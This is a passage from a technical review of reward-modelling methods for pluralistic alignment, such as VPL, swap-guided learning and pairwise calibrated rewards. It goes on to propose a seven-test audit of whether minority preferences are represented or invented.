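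Having few choices per user makes the problem worse. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, studied federated learning, in which each user's data stay on that user's device. They argue that with so little data on each device, the penalty outweighs the fit to users' choices. In their plots of $z$, users who valued helpfulness and users who valued harmlessness stayed mixed throughout training.

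### Reversing a user's choices

Kim and Kim test for collapse by pairing each user with an imaginary one who has the opposite preferences. They swap the chosen and rejected response in every pair of the user's recorded choices, then run the encoder again. If the encoder has learned anything about preferences, its output should change.

They ran this test on a simple dataset about pets, in which two types of user agree on the best and worst animal but disagree about cats and dogs. With a 3-billion-parameter language model, the mean of $z$ changed sign after the swap and the variance stayed about the same. With an 8-billion-parameter model, neither changed, which indicates collapse.

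Their remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), trains the encoder to show the healthy pattern. It adds the loss

$$\tfrac12\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the variance and $\eta$ is 0.1. The loss is lowest when reversing the choices reverses the mean and leaves the variance alone. A second addition turns the bell curve into a more flexible distribution, using the reversed choices to separate information about preferences from background information. A third lets the reward function adjust how much it relies on $z$.

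The table shows how often each method predicted users' choices correctly, in per cent:

| Data | Language model | Single reward | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 3B | 57.5 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Pets | 8B | 60.7 | 75.3 | 100.0 |
| Two types | 3B | 62.3 | 62.4 | 63.3 |
| Two types | 8B | 62.6 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| Four types | 3B | 57.1 | 57.0 | 61.6 |
| Four types | 8B | 57.4 | 57.1 | 62.2 |

SPL gained four to five points where VPL had collapsed completely, and about one point on the data with two types. (VPL's 75.3 per cent on Pets is hard to square with the swap test, since a model whose variable never moves should do no better than a single reward function. The two results may come from different training runs.)

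A variable can differ between users without improving predictions. Kim and Kim count a dimension of $z$ as active if its mean varies across users by more than a small threshold. On the data with two types, 88 per cent of VPL's dimensions were active in the smaller model, yet VPL's accuracy was within 0.2 points of that of the single reward function. On the data with four types, adding the swap loss alone to VPL raised the share of active dimensions from zero to 46 per cent but raised accuracy by only half a point.

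Removing the swap loss from SPL while keeping the other two additions lowered accuracy from 61.6 to 58.5 per cent in the smaller model, but only from 62.21 to 62.08 per cent in the larger one. Neither comparison removes swapping entirely, because the flexible distribution also uses the reversed choices.

These experiments do not test small minorities. The dataset with four types has exactly twice as many simulated users as the one with two, which is consistent with all types being the same size. The swap test also reverses all of a user's choices, which is more extreme than most real disagreement. A minority usually shares many of the majority's preferences, such as wanting accurate answers, and differs on a few questions. An encoder could respond strongly to a full reversal and still miss a difference on one choice in ten.

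*VISTA* (2026), a method for predicting people's survey answers, uses the same kind of swap loss to keep its model from making identical predictions for everyone. Because an encoder trained on the whole population may describe some individuals badly, *VISTA* also adjusts each user's variable after the encoder's first estimate, taking 100 steps to fit it to that user's answers. This could help people with unusual views, if the rest of the model can represent those views.

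Koo and colleagues' remedy brings back equal group sizes. A central server sorts users into two clusters with balanced k-means, and the training loss pulls each user's $z$ toward a reference point for their cluster. In the main experiment, half the users valued helpfulness and half valued harmlessness, so equal clusters were correct. They also tried 80/20 splits with ten users, where two clusters of five would put three of the eight majority users with both minority users.

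The minority did not lose much. When users who valued harmlessness fell from 50 to 20 per cent, the chatbot's win rate on harmlessness fell from 89.2 to 87.2 per cent. When users who valued helpfulness were the 20 per cent instead, the win rate on helpfulness fell from 66.5 to 64.9 per cent. Each evaluation used at most 30 responses, so chance could explain either change. The clusters may do little harm here because each user's $z$ also depends on their own choices. Koo and colleagues did not compare balanced k-means with ordinary k-means, so the effect of balancing is unknown.

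### Matching the observed proportions

VPL needs several choices that it can link to one user. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a method for data without annotator identities, as long as several people judge each pair. It learns reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that sum to one. Each function casts a vote for the response it scores higher, so the total weight in favour of $a$ over $b$ is

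$$\hat p(x,a,b) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,a) > r_j(x,b)\big].$$

The set of functions is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the total weight of the functions that prefer $a$ equals the share of annotators who prefer $a$. If 90 per cent of annotators prefer $a$, for example, functions with 90 per cent of the weight should prefer it too. The set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between the weight and the share is at most $\varepsilon$. The weights follow the data, and no term pushes them toward $1/k$.

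The main theorem is that a number of reward functions proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is always enough to keep the average squared error within $\varepsilon$, however many annotators there are and however much they disagree. In a simple version of the argument, we draw $k$ annotators at random and give each one's reward function a weight of $1/k$. On a pair where a share $p$ of the population prefers $a$, the share in the sample has a variance of $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. The average squared error over all possible samples is therefore at most $1/(4k)$, so at least one sample has an error no larger than that. With 25 functions, it is possible to get an error of at most 0.01.

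An average squared error of 0.01 is small, but it is large enough to hide a minority of 10 per cent. Suppose a set of functions leaves out a group with share $p$ and otherwise represents the population perfectly. Its predicted share is off by at most $p$ on any pair, so the squared error is at most $p^2$. For a group of 10 per cent, that is 0.01, even if the group disagrees with everyone else about everything. To be sure that the set hasn't left out a 5 per cent group that disagrees this much, the error would have to be below 0.0025, and the simple argument then needs more than 100 functions.

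Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove outliers with only a limited increase in calibration error. They score each reward function by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, and treat it as an outlier if its score is far above the lowest achievable one. They aim to exclude extreme views that most annotators would reject, but a view can also score high just because it is uncommon. If 90 per cent of annotators always disagree with the other 10 per cent, the minority's function scores 0.9 and the majority's scores 0.1. A rule that removes functions with more than five times the lowest score would remove the minority's, and the calibration error would rise only from zero to 0.01.

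### Training one function at a time

Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard (NP-hard) even when there is one prompt and the developer knows the true share for every pair. Halpern and colleagues therefore use an approximate method:

1. Train one reward model to match the share of annotators who preferred each response.
2. Compute the remaining error on every pair.
3. Train another reward model to predict that error, keeping the earlier models fixed.
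4. Choose new weights for all the models to minimise the total squared error, and return to step 2.

A new model gets weight only if it reduces the error, so this procedure doesn't need a guard against collapse. But it gives small groups low priority. If the first model always sides with the majority, its error is 0.5 on an evenly split pair and 0.1 on a pair split 90/10. The squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, so an evenly split pair counts 25 times as much as a 90/10 pair when the next model starts training.

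The researchers trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, three with human annotators and one with ten existing reward models as annotators. They compared the calibration error on new prompts with the lowest error possible for a single model that puts all its weight on the majority's choice. Sets of two to four trained models had lower error than this on every dataset, and the gains levelled off at about six. The trained models also ranked new responses differently, so they were not copies of one another.

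The limit is easy to beat because it makes a single function vote all or nothing. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts a probability, so it can match an uneven split on a single pair exactly. The experiments show that a few voting functions can reproduce disagreement better than one can, but not that any of the functions corresponds to a group of people, which the method does not aim for. Halpern and colleagues note that, as with other pooled data, infinitely many populations would produce the same shares.

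### Two questions with the same shares

Suppose annotators answer two questions, each with a first and a second option, and each question splits them 50/50. Two very different populations fit these results:

| Preferred options | Two camps | Four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| First on both | 50% | 25% |
| First, then second | 0% | 25% |
| Second, then first | 0% | 25% |
| Second on both | 50% | 25% |

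Two reward functions with equal weights, one for each camp, are perfectly calibrated for both populations. But half the people in the second population have a combination of views that neither function represents, so either function gives them the wrong answer to one of the two questions. Four functions with equal weights are also perfectly calibrated for both populations, but in the first population, half the weight goes to groups that don't exist.

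The same ambiguity affects minorities. If 10 per cent of annotators dissent on each of two questions, the same people may dissent on both, or the dissenters may be two separate groups that together make up 20 per cent of the population. A single reward function that has a weight of 10 per cent and dissents on both questions matches the shares in either case. In the second case, it combines two minority views that no one holds together. Asking each person both questions would distinguish the two cases.

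Calibration can also invent a group from a single question. In the worked example, 18 per cent of the choices favour option 2, so a calibrated set gives 18 per cent of its weight to reward functions that favour it, whether the true minority is 10 per cent of users or does not exist.

Even with a correct set of functions, the system has to choose which one to use for a given user. Halpern and colleagues suggest, among other options, picking a function at random with probability proportional to its weight. With a 90/10 split, the minority would get its preferred answer 10 per cent of the time. To do better for both groups, the system has to offer several answers or learn what the current user wants.

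### Tastes outside the shared features

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) models each person's preferences with their own weights on shared features, much as SharedRep-RLHF does for each group. The model learns the features from many raters' choices, each labeled with the rater who made it. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights, and about 30 choices are enough. Here the weights can be negative, so a minority that wants the exact opposite of the majority needs no feature of its own.

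A minority that cares about something else does need one. Suppose the features capture length and formality, and a user cares only about whether an answer cites sources. If citations are unrelated to length and formality, the model will predict this user's choices no better than chance, and more choices from the user will not help. If answers with citations tend to be longer, the model will learn that the user likes length. If the differences between answers in length and citations are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, it would predict about 60 per cent of the user's choices correctly, and a chatbot trained on its scores could learn to write longer answers without citing anything.

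Whether the model learns a feature for a small group depends partly on who the raters are. Barreto and colleagues prove an error bound that can be reduced to zero by adding raters, but not by collecting more choices from each rater. With 100 randomly chosen raters, there is a 37 per cent chance that none belongs to a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population.

In their main experiments, every simulated user liked or disliked each of the same 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. Given ten choices from each new user, the model correctly predicted about 70 per cent of further choices. Features learned without distinguishing between raters did no better than a single shared reward, even after the researchers fitted separate weights for each user. But no user's preferences depended on anything beyond the 13 properties, so these experiments could not test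 how the model handles a preference outside the shared features.

A later experiment by Barreto and colleagues came closer. It used eight or ten existing reward models as the users and held out one at a time. The method matched or beat a single shared reward in most cases. However, the researchers had removed every example on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority, so the test excluded cases where a model was alone or nearly alone in its preference.

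Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, find shared features without knowing who made each choice. For each pair of simulated robot or driving behaviours, they subtract the embedding of the rejected behaviour from that of the chosen one, then use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most. Reversing a choice only flips the sign of the difference, so the choices affect these directions only through the average difference, which the analysis subtracts. The directions therefore mainly describe how the recorded behaviours vary. A group's size has little effect on whether the features cover its taste, but a taste for something that rarely varies in the recordings may have no feature.

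Kalra and colleagues tested their method on new users whose goals were absent from the training choices. Without annotator identities, average accuracy was 94 per cent on a task with four places for a robot arm to reach, and 78 per cent on a driving task. Some goals in the robot task are opposites, such as reaching left and reaching right, and the method keeps both a direction and its reverse. The shared features could therefore still cover the preferences of a user with an unseen goal.

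## How to audit whether minorities are represented

To detect invented groups and erased minorities, an auditor needs evidence about people as well as about the model. The developer first has to decide whose preferences count and check that the data contain enough of those preferences. The audit can then proceed through seven tests, starting with simulated users, which require only computing time, then moving to real annotators' choices and finally to the chatbot itself.

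### Whose preferences count

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works on representing varied preferences and argues that anyone who claims success has to state whose preferences define it. A minority's share can differ between the hired annotators, the chatbot's users and a country's adult population. If a group makes up 2 per cent of annotators but 10 per cent of users, a model could match the annotators' preferences perfectly and still badly under-represent that group of users.

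The developer also has to state what the model should do when people disagree. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims: reproducing how common each view is, responding faithfully when a user states a preference, and showing the range of views people hold. Giving a 10 per cent minority a component with a weight of 10 per cent meets the first aim, while the worst-off rule in MaxMin-RLHF departs from it by design. Only 29 of the 70 works met the survey's requirement to name both an aim and a population with measured preferences.

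Their minimum reporting standard covers the aim, the population, the methods for sampling it and for collecting judgments and model outputs, and the metric. Claims about subgroups also need sample sizes and uncertainty. For a reward model with several components, a developer should also report the penalty's form and strength, the number of components, and whether "share" means the share of users, comparisons or routing weight.

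### How many annotators

If a group has no members among the annotators, no analysis of the annotators' choices will find it. With 100 randomly recruited annotators, the chance of missing a 2 per cent group is $0.98^{100}$, or 13 per cent. One member is little better than none, because nobody can distinguish one person's taste from a group's. Ten members is a reasonable minimum, and recruiting about 785 annotators gives a 95 per cent chance of including at least ten from a 2 per cent group.

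| Group's share | Chance that 100 annotators include no member | Annotators needed for a 95% chance of ten members |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 1,570 |
| 2% | 13% | 785 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 310 |
| 10% | below 0.01% | 155 |
| 20% | below 0.01% | 75 |

Collecting more comparisons from the same people does not change these figures, but a screening questionnaire can. The developer asks thousands of people two or three short questions, then hires everyone who gives the uncommon answer and a sample of the rest. To calculate totals for the population, the developer must then reweight the groups to match their true shares.

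### What the disagreement consists of

Annotators often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of chatbot responses. They found conflicting preferences on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. They assigned one or more causes to each conflict in a sample. In HelpSteer2, length contributed to 44 per cent of the sampled conflicts, formatting to 32, errors to 24 and vague prompts to 22. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste.

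Zhang and colleagues' 2024 reward models gave scores that were about as decisive on disputed pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, whether they were trained on the majority's label or on every annotator's label. The original public release of HelpSteer2 also excluded samples with high disagreement, so a developer who starts from it is missing some of the evidence about minorities.

Two people might disagree about a difference in length, but that difference doesn't show whether either would make the same choice next week. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of stability in two datasets with scores from 0 to 100. PRISM (the survey dataset, not the reward model) contains ratings of conversations with language models by people in many countries, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When one person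 scored two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of cases in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms. One PRISM annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree, ranging from answers that reflect no preference, through judgments people make on the spot, to settled preferences. They classified 44 repeated items with conflicting scores and judged that 57 per cent reflected no preference and 32 per cent reflected judgments made on the spot. They had already identified all 44 as inconsistent, so these percentages do not describe annotations in general.

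Dropping inconsistent annotators changes whose views remain in the data. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and filtering out the inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The inconsistent annotators may have been careless, or they may hold real but less settled views. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't use these traits to screen for it in advance, but could measure it directly by repeating a few items for every annotator.

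Repetition can miss differences in how people interpret a question, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. If one person reads "helpful" as "informative" and another reads it as "supportive", both can answer consistently. A model might then give them separate components when it would be better to clarify the question.

Missing answers can look like disagreement too. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, analysed emotion labels from three people for 1,677 passages of a Hemingway novel. One of the three labelled only 184 passages. This person's agreement with the most active annotator, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.08 over the whole book and 0.39 on those 184 passages. But agreement between the other two also rose on those passages, from 0.38 to 0.49, so the selection was unusual and the rise from 0.08 to 0.39 can't be attributed to missing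 labels alone. The study covered emotion labels, but annotators can skip preference comparisons in the same way, so a preference dataset should record skips, ties and "no preference" as different answers.

### Test 1: users who all agree

The null test trains the model on a population that has no minority:

1. Fit a single reward function to the real data.
2. Keep the real prompts, responses and number of comparisons per user, but replace every choice with a random one drawn from that function's Bradley-Terry probabilities.
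3. Train the model with several components on these choices, using the usual penalty.
4. On new pairs, count how often two components favour different responses.

All the simulated users have the same preferences, so a component that clearly disagrees with the others is an invented group. Components that duplicate one another do not count as invented groups. Components will also differ on some near ties by chance, so the developer needs to know how much disagreement to expect. If the developer simulates 19 datasets and real users differ no more than simulated ones, the real data would produce the highest of the 20 counts only 5 per cent of the time.

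One simulated dataset is not enough to set an audit's alarm threshold. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested an audit for medical risk models on synthetic patients. The false alarms and missed changes in its monitoring step depended far more on the random sample of patients than on the disease, and an alarm threshold tuned on one sample did not transfer to others.

A model that ignores differences between users passes the null test perfectly, so passing isn't evidence that real minorities have components. The simulated noise is also simpler than real inconsistency. Suppose half of the users choose option 1 with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.69. Everyone prefers option 1, but a model that links each person's choices could correctly separate the more consistent users from the less consistent ones. A second version of the test should include such users. Components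 that rank responses in the same order but with different confidence reflect differences in consistency, not conflicting preferences.

### Test 2: a planted minority

In this test, the developer gives a known preference to 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 per cent of users in the simulated population by changing their choices according to a fixed rule. For example, these users might choose the shorter response 90 per cent of the time whenever the other is at least twice as long. After training, the developer looks for a component that predicts these users' choices.

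The developer can measure recovery by checking the component's predictions against those of a single reward function and those of the rule itself, which sets the best possible score. The developer should select the component on half of the planted users' comparisons and score it on the other half, because picking the best of eight components on the same comparisons used to score it would make recovery look better than it is.

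Predicted probabilities are worth plotting alongside accuracy. For the worked example with four components under an equal-size constraint, the component most favourable to the minority would give these results:

| Planted share | Prediction for option 1 | Accuracy on the minority's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.87 | 10% |
| 2% | 0.84 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.74 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.58 | 10% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 90% |

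Accuracy stays flat and then jumps, while the probabilities change steadily. Under an average-use penalty, where accuracy jumps would also depend on the penalty's strength.

The main result is the smallest minority share that the model recovers reliably across several seeds. If that share is 5 per cent, the lack of a component for a smaller group is not evidence that the real data contains no such group.

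The planted group has to be made up of people, with the same rule applied to every choice each person makes. Reversing a random tenth of all labels, as in PrefMoE's robustness experiment, only adds noise. Planting several kinds of minority also helps, because a group that reverses every choice, like the imaginary users in the choice-flipping test, is easier to find than one that disagrees on a single topic.

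Success with one kind of minority may not carry over to another. One step in Roy and colleagues' audit diagnoses the source of a disparity. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly, but when they gave it the wrong variables to examine, it recovered none of 48 cases, and nothing in its output indicated a problem. They point out that a clean result can have at least three explanations: no disparity exists, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for a disparity to show.

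### Test 3: other settings and other seeds

The developer next retrains the model on the real data with different penalty strengths, numbers of components and random seeds. The settings should include no penalty, as well as half and double the usual number of components. Component 2 in one run may correspond to component 5 in another, so the developer has to match components across runs by correlating their predictions on a fixed set of pairs.

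If each component's share falls from about 25 to about 12.5 per cent when the designer raises the number of components, $K$, from four to eight, the shares reflect the choice of $K$ and not the population. A component that keeps the same users and a share near 10 per cent at both settings is a better candidate for a real group.

If a component appears only in the run with the penalty, it could represent an invented group, or the run without the penalty could have collapsed and lost a real one. To tell these apart, the developer can continue training the penalised model without the penalty. A component that predicts a real group's preferences well should survive, but a duplicate of another component can survive too, so the developer also has to compare the components' predictions.

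One run per setting is too few. Even if a component appears in all ten runs with different seeds, the true rate at which it appears could be as low as 74 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend checking that an inferred component is stable when researchers resample the data. For groups of people, that means resampling annotators, each with all their comparisons. A resample of the same size, drawn with replacement, typically leaves out more than a third of the original people, so a real group with ten members may fail this check.

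Some artefacts appear under every setting. K-means can split the data in the same irrelevant way in every run, and a component can repeatedly group annotators who tend to click whichever response appears first.

### Test 4: predicting a person's other choices

A component that describes a group of people should help predict what its members choose next. To test this, the developer takes annotators who were not in the training data, uses some of each person's comparisons to choose a component for them, and predicts the rest. The developer then repeats the predictions after giving each person the component of someone else chosen at random. If the predictions are just as accurate after the swap, the components do not capture lasting differences between people.

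The test needs enough informative comparisons per person, meaning comparisons on which the groups disagree. In the worked example, five choices between the two options clearly identify 92 per cent of minority users and leave another 7 per cent equally likely to belong to either group. Fewer than 1 per cent of majority users are left uncertain or put in the wrong group. But if two groups disagree on only one comparison in ten, it takes about 50 comparisons to get five informative ones. For people with very few comparisons, response times may help. Halpern and colleagues note that the time a person takes to choose can indicate how strong a preference is, which the choice alone does not show.

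Log loss is useful here because it heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. In the worked example, the minority is 10 per cent of users but accounts for 85 per cent of the possible reduction in loss, since a single reward function gives the minority's usual choice a probability of only 0.18. The developer should still report the reduction for each component, so that a gain for one group can't hide a loss for another.

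Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking whether a component adds any predictive power to simple predictors, such as a few of the person's earlier answers. A component that predicts no better than the rule "this person usually picks the longer response" may still describe a real preference, but the developer has no reason to infer broader values from it.

Habits unrelated to the responses can also predict future choices. Someone who tends to pick the first response will probably keep doing so, and randomising the order reveals this habit. Öhman and colleagues faced a similar problem in a second emotion dataset with 82 annotators, some of whom applied many more labels than others. They subtracted each person's general tendency before examining their use of particular pairs of emotions, and individual differences remained.

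### Test 5: shares compared with an independent count

An equal-use penalty directly affects the share of users assigned to each component, so the developer needs to measure group sizes independently of the model. One way is to give a random sample of the target population several comparisons designed to reveal the preference that a component seems to represent. If 10 per cent of 1,000 respondents show that preference, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 8 to 12 per cent, so a component with 25 per cent of users would be far too large.

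Both figures have to count the same thing, either users or comparisons.

A model can get a share right and still make serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, one choosing an option 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. A model that swaps the two groups' probabilities correctly predicts an overall rate of 50 per cent but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. When the developer knows who belongs to each group, as with planted users, the adjusted Rand index can measure how well the model's clusters match the groups person by person, though it can be high even when a small group has no cluster of its own. A survey also can't count a group that nobody thought to ask about.

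### Test 6: accuracy for each group, with intervals

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) defines a fair reward model as one that matches human preferences about equally often for every group. Measuring this takes more people than it may seem. Suppose ten members of a group each made 20 test comparisons, and the model predicted 70 per cent of them correctly. If all 200 results were independent, the 95 per cent interval would be about 6 points either way. But results from the same person tend to be alike. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, the variance is larger by a factor of

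$$1 + (20-1)\times 0.1 = 2.9,$$

and the interval grows to about 11 points either way. More comparisons from the same ten people could never bring it below 9. An interval of 5 points takes about 47 members, which for a 2 per cent group means recruiting about 2,350 annotators at random.

If a group has only ten members, the model's accuracy for that group would have to be about 15 points lower than for the majority for the developer to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. A report should state this smallest detectable gap for each group. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic data, the number of significant results for a characteristic such as income or housing correlated at 0.56 with the size of the gap, and at 0.78 with the size of the gap relative to the smallest detectable gap. A developer who tests 60 groups at the 5 per cent level would flag three on average even if there were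 no real gaps, and so has to correct for multiple tests.

An average within a group can mislead too. In one version of Fu and colleagues' satisfaction model, sorting users into clusters raised the overall F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.55 to 0.75, and the minority's weighted average from 0.41 to 0.56. But the minority's score for high satisfaction fell from 0.49 to 0.18, which suggests that the model improved mainly by predicting dissatisfaction for these users. Fu and colleagues also list subgroups of two to five users, with scores ranging from 0 to 1 and no intervals. With so few people, these scores may be mostly due to chance.

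*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy by country on the PRISM dataset. Each of seven countries had its own reward model, fine-tuned from the same general model. Average accuracy was 62 per cent on all of a country's test pairs but 27 per cent on pairs where its annotators had disagreed with the general model. The second figure is low partly because the general model gets all of those pairs wrong and the fine-tuning started from it.

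Overall accuracy was also a poor guide to how the methods differed. Two versions of Oh and colleagues' method scored 62.7 and 63.4 per cent overall, but 40.6 and 28.7 per cent on the pairs with disagreement. A developer who chose by overall accuracy would have picked the version that predicted fewer of each country's distinctive choices. Oh and colleagues do not think a higher score on those pairs is always better, since some may reflect errors or extreme views. Their method therefore gives less weight to the pairs with the strongest disagreement. This can reduce noise, but it would also reduce the influence of a minority with firm and unusual preferences.

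### Demographic groups

Datasets that describe their annotators usually record demographics, so published audits tend to use those. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with survey answers from 60 demographic groups in the United States. For each question, Elle scored every possible answer with the reward model, converted the scores to percentages and measured how close these were to each group's answers. How closely the percentages matched the groups' answers overall depended mostly on the model. The order of the groups varied less, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

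How closely a model matches survey opinions depends partly on how far apart its scores are. On a question that splits people 60/40, a model that scores the more popular answer 0.4 higher gives a predicted split of almost exactly 60/40, while one that scores it 4 higher gives 98/2, even though both models rank the same answer first. Matching survey opinions is also a different task from predicting which of two chatbot responses a group's members would choose.

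An audit may also concern the people the content depicts. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that race and gender significantly predict the scores that image reward models give to pictures of people. That is a serious problem, but it doesn't show whose judgments the models have learned. Wu and Bodhwani also distinguish the people in an image from the people whose preferences define success.

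Demographic labels are a useful check because they can reveal a badly served group that the developer didn't expect, but they are a poor way to define preference groups. Suppose 15 per cent of people under 30 and 8 per cent of older people hold the minority preference in the worked example, and the model always predicts option 1. It is right on 78 per cent of younger people's choices and 84 per cent of older people's. An audit by age would show a gap of 6 points, while the gap between people with the majority and minority preferences is 80 points. If the minority preference were equally common at every age, the audit would show no gap.

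Researchers can reverse the order and group people by behaviour first. *Are you sure?* (2025), a paper on content moderation, sorts annotators into four clusters by how their labels compare with a model's predictions, then compares the clusters' demographics. It treats the model as fair if the clusters are demographically similar. This would be too lenient for preferences, because the model could still predict very poorly for a minority spread evenly across demographic groups. But clustering by behaviour can reveal such a minority, and demographics then help describe who is in it. Wu and Bodhwani similarly use group labels to define and audit a population without assuming that its members share a viewpoint. Oh and colleagues also warn that treating a country as one group can obscure minorities within it.

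### Test 7: removing a component

In the last test, the developer removes a component of the reward model, retrains the chatbot and compares its responses, since users interact with the chatbot rather than the reward model. The developer also needs to retrain it a few times with nothing removed, because a different random seed alone changes some responses. Any duplicates of the component must be removed with it, or the remaining copies will hide the effect.

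A component can represent a minority perfectly and still make no difference. In the standard method, the ideal chatbot gives response $y$ a probability proportional to

$$q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $q_0$ is again the original chatbot and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for departing from it. In the worked example, the majority's reward difference is 2.2 in favour of option 1 and the minority's is 2.2 in favour of option 2. If the developer averages the rewards by group size, the difference is 1.76 in favour of option 1. Suppose $q_0$ gives both options equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the trained chatbot gives option 1 in 85 per cent of cases, and removing the minority's component raises this to 90. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives option 2 less than once in 40 million responses even with the minority's component in place. Halpern and colleagues call this kind of narrowing preference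 collapse.

The worst-off rule can produce the opposite result. If both reward functions have the same scale and midpoint, the chatbot gives the two options equally often. Without the minority's component and with $\beta = 0.1$, it gives option 1 almost every time.

A version of this test that skips retraining takes less compute. The developer generates 16 responses to each prompt with the original chatbot, finds the highest-scoring response with and without the component, and counts how often the two differ. This measures how much the component affects the choice among existing responses, but it can miss changes that only appear after long training.

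A large change shows that the component has influence, but a component for an invented group can have influence too. The developer therefore has to ask annotators, both those whom test 4 assigned to the component and those it assigned to other components, to compare responses from the two chatbots without knowing which is which. If the component's own members do not prefer the chatbot trained with it, the component is not serving them, even if its share is large.
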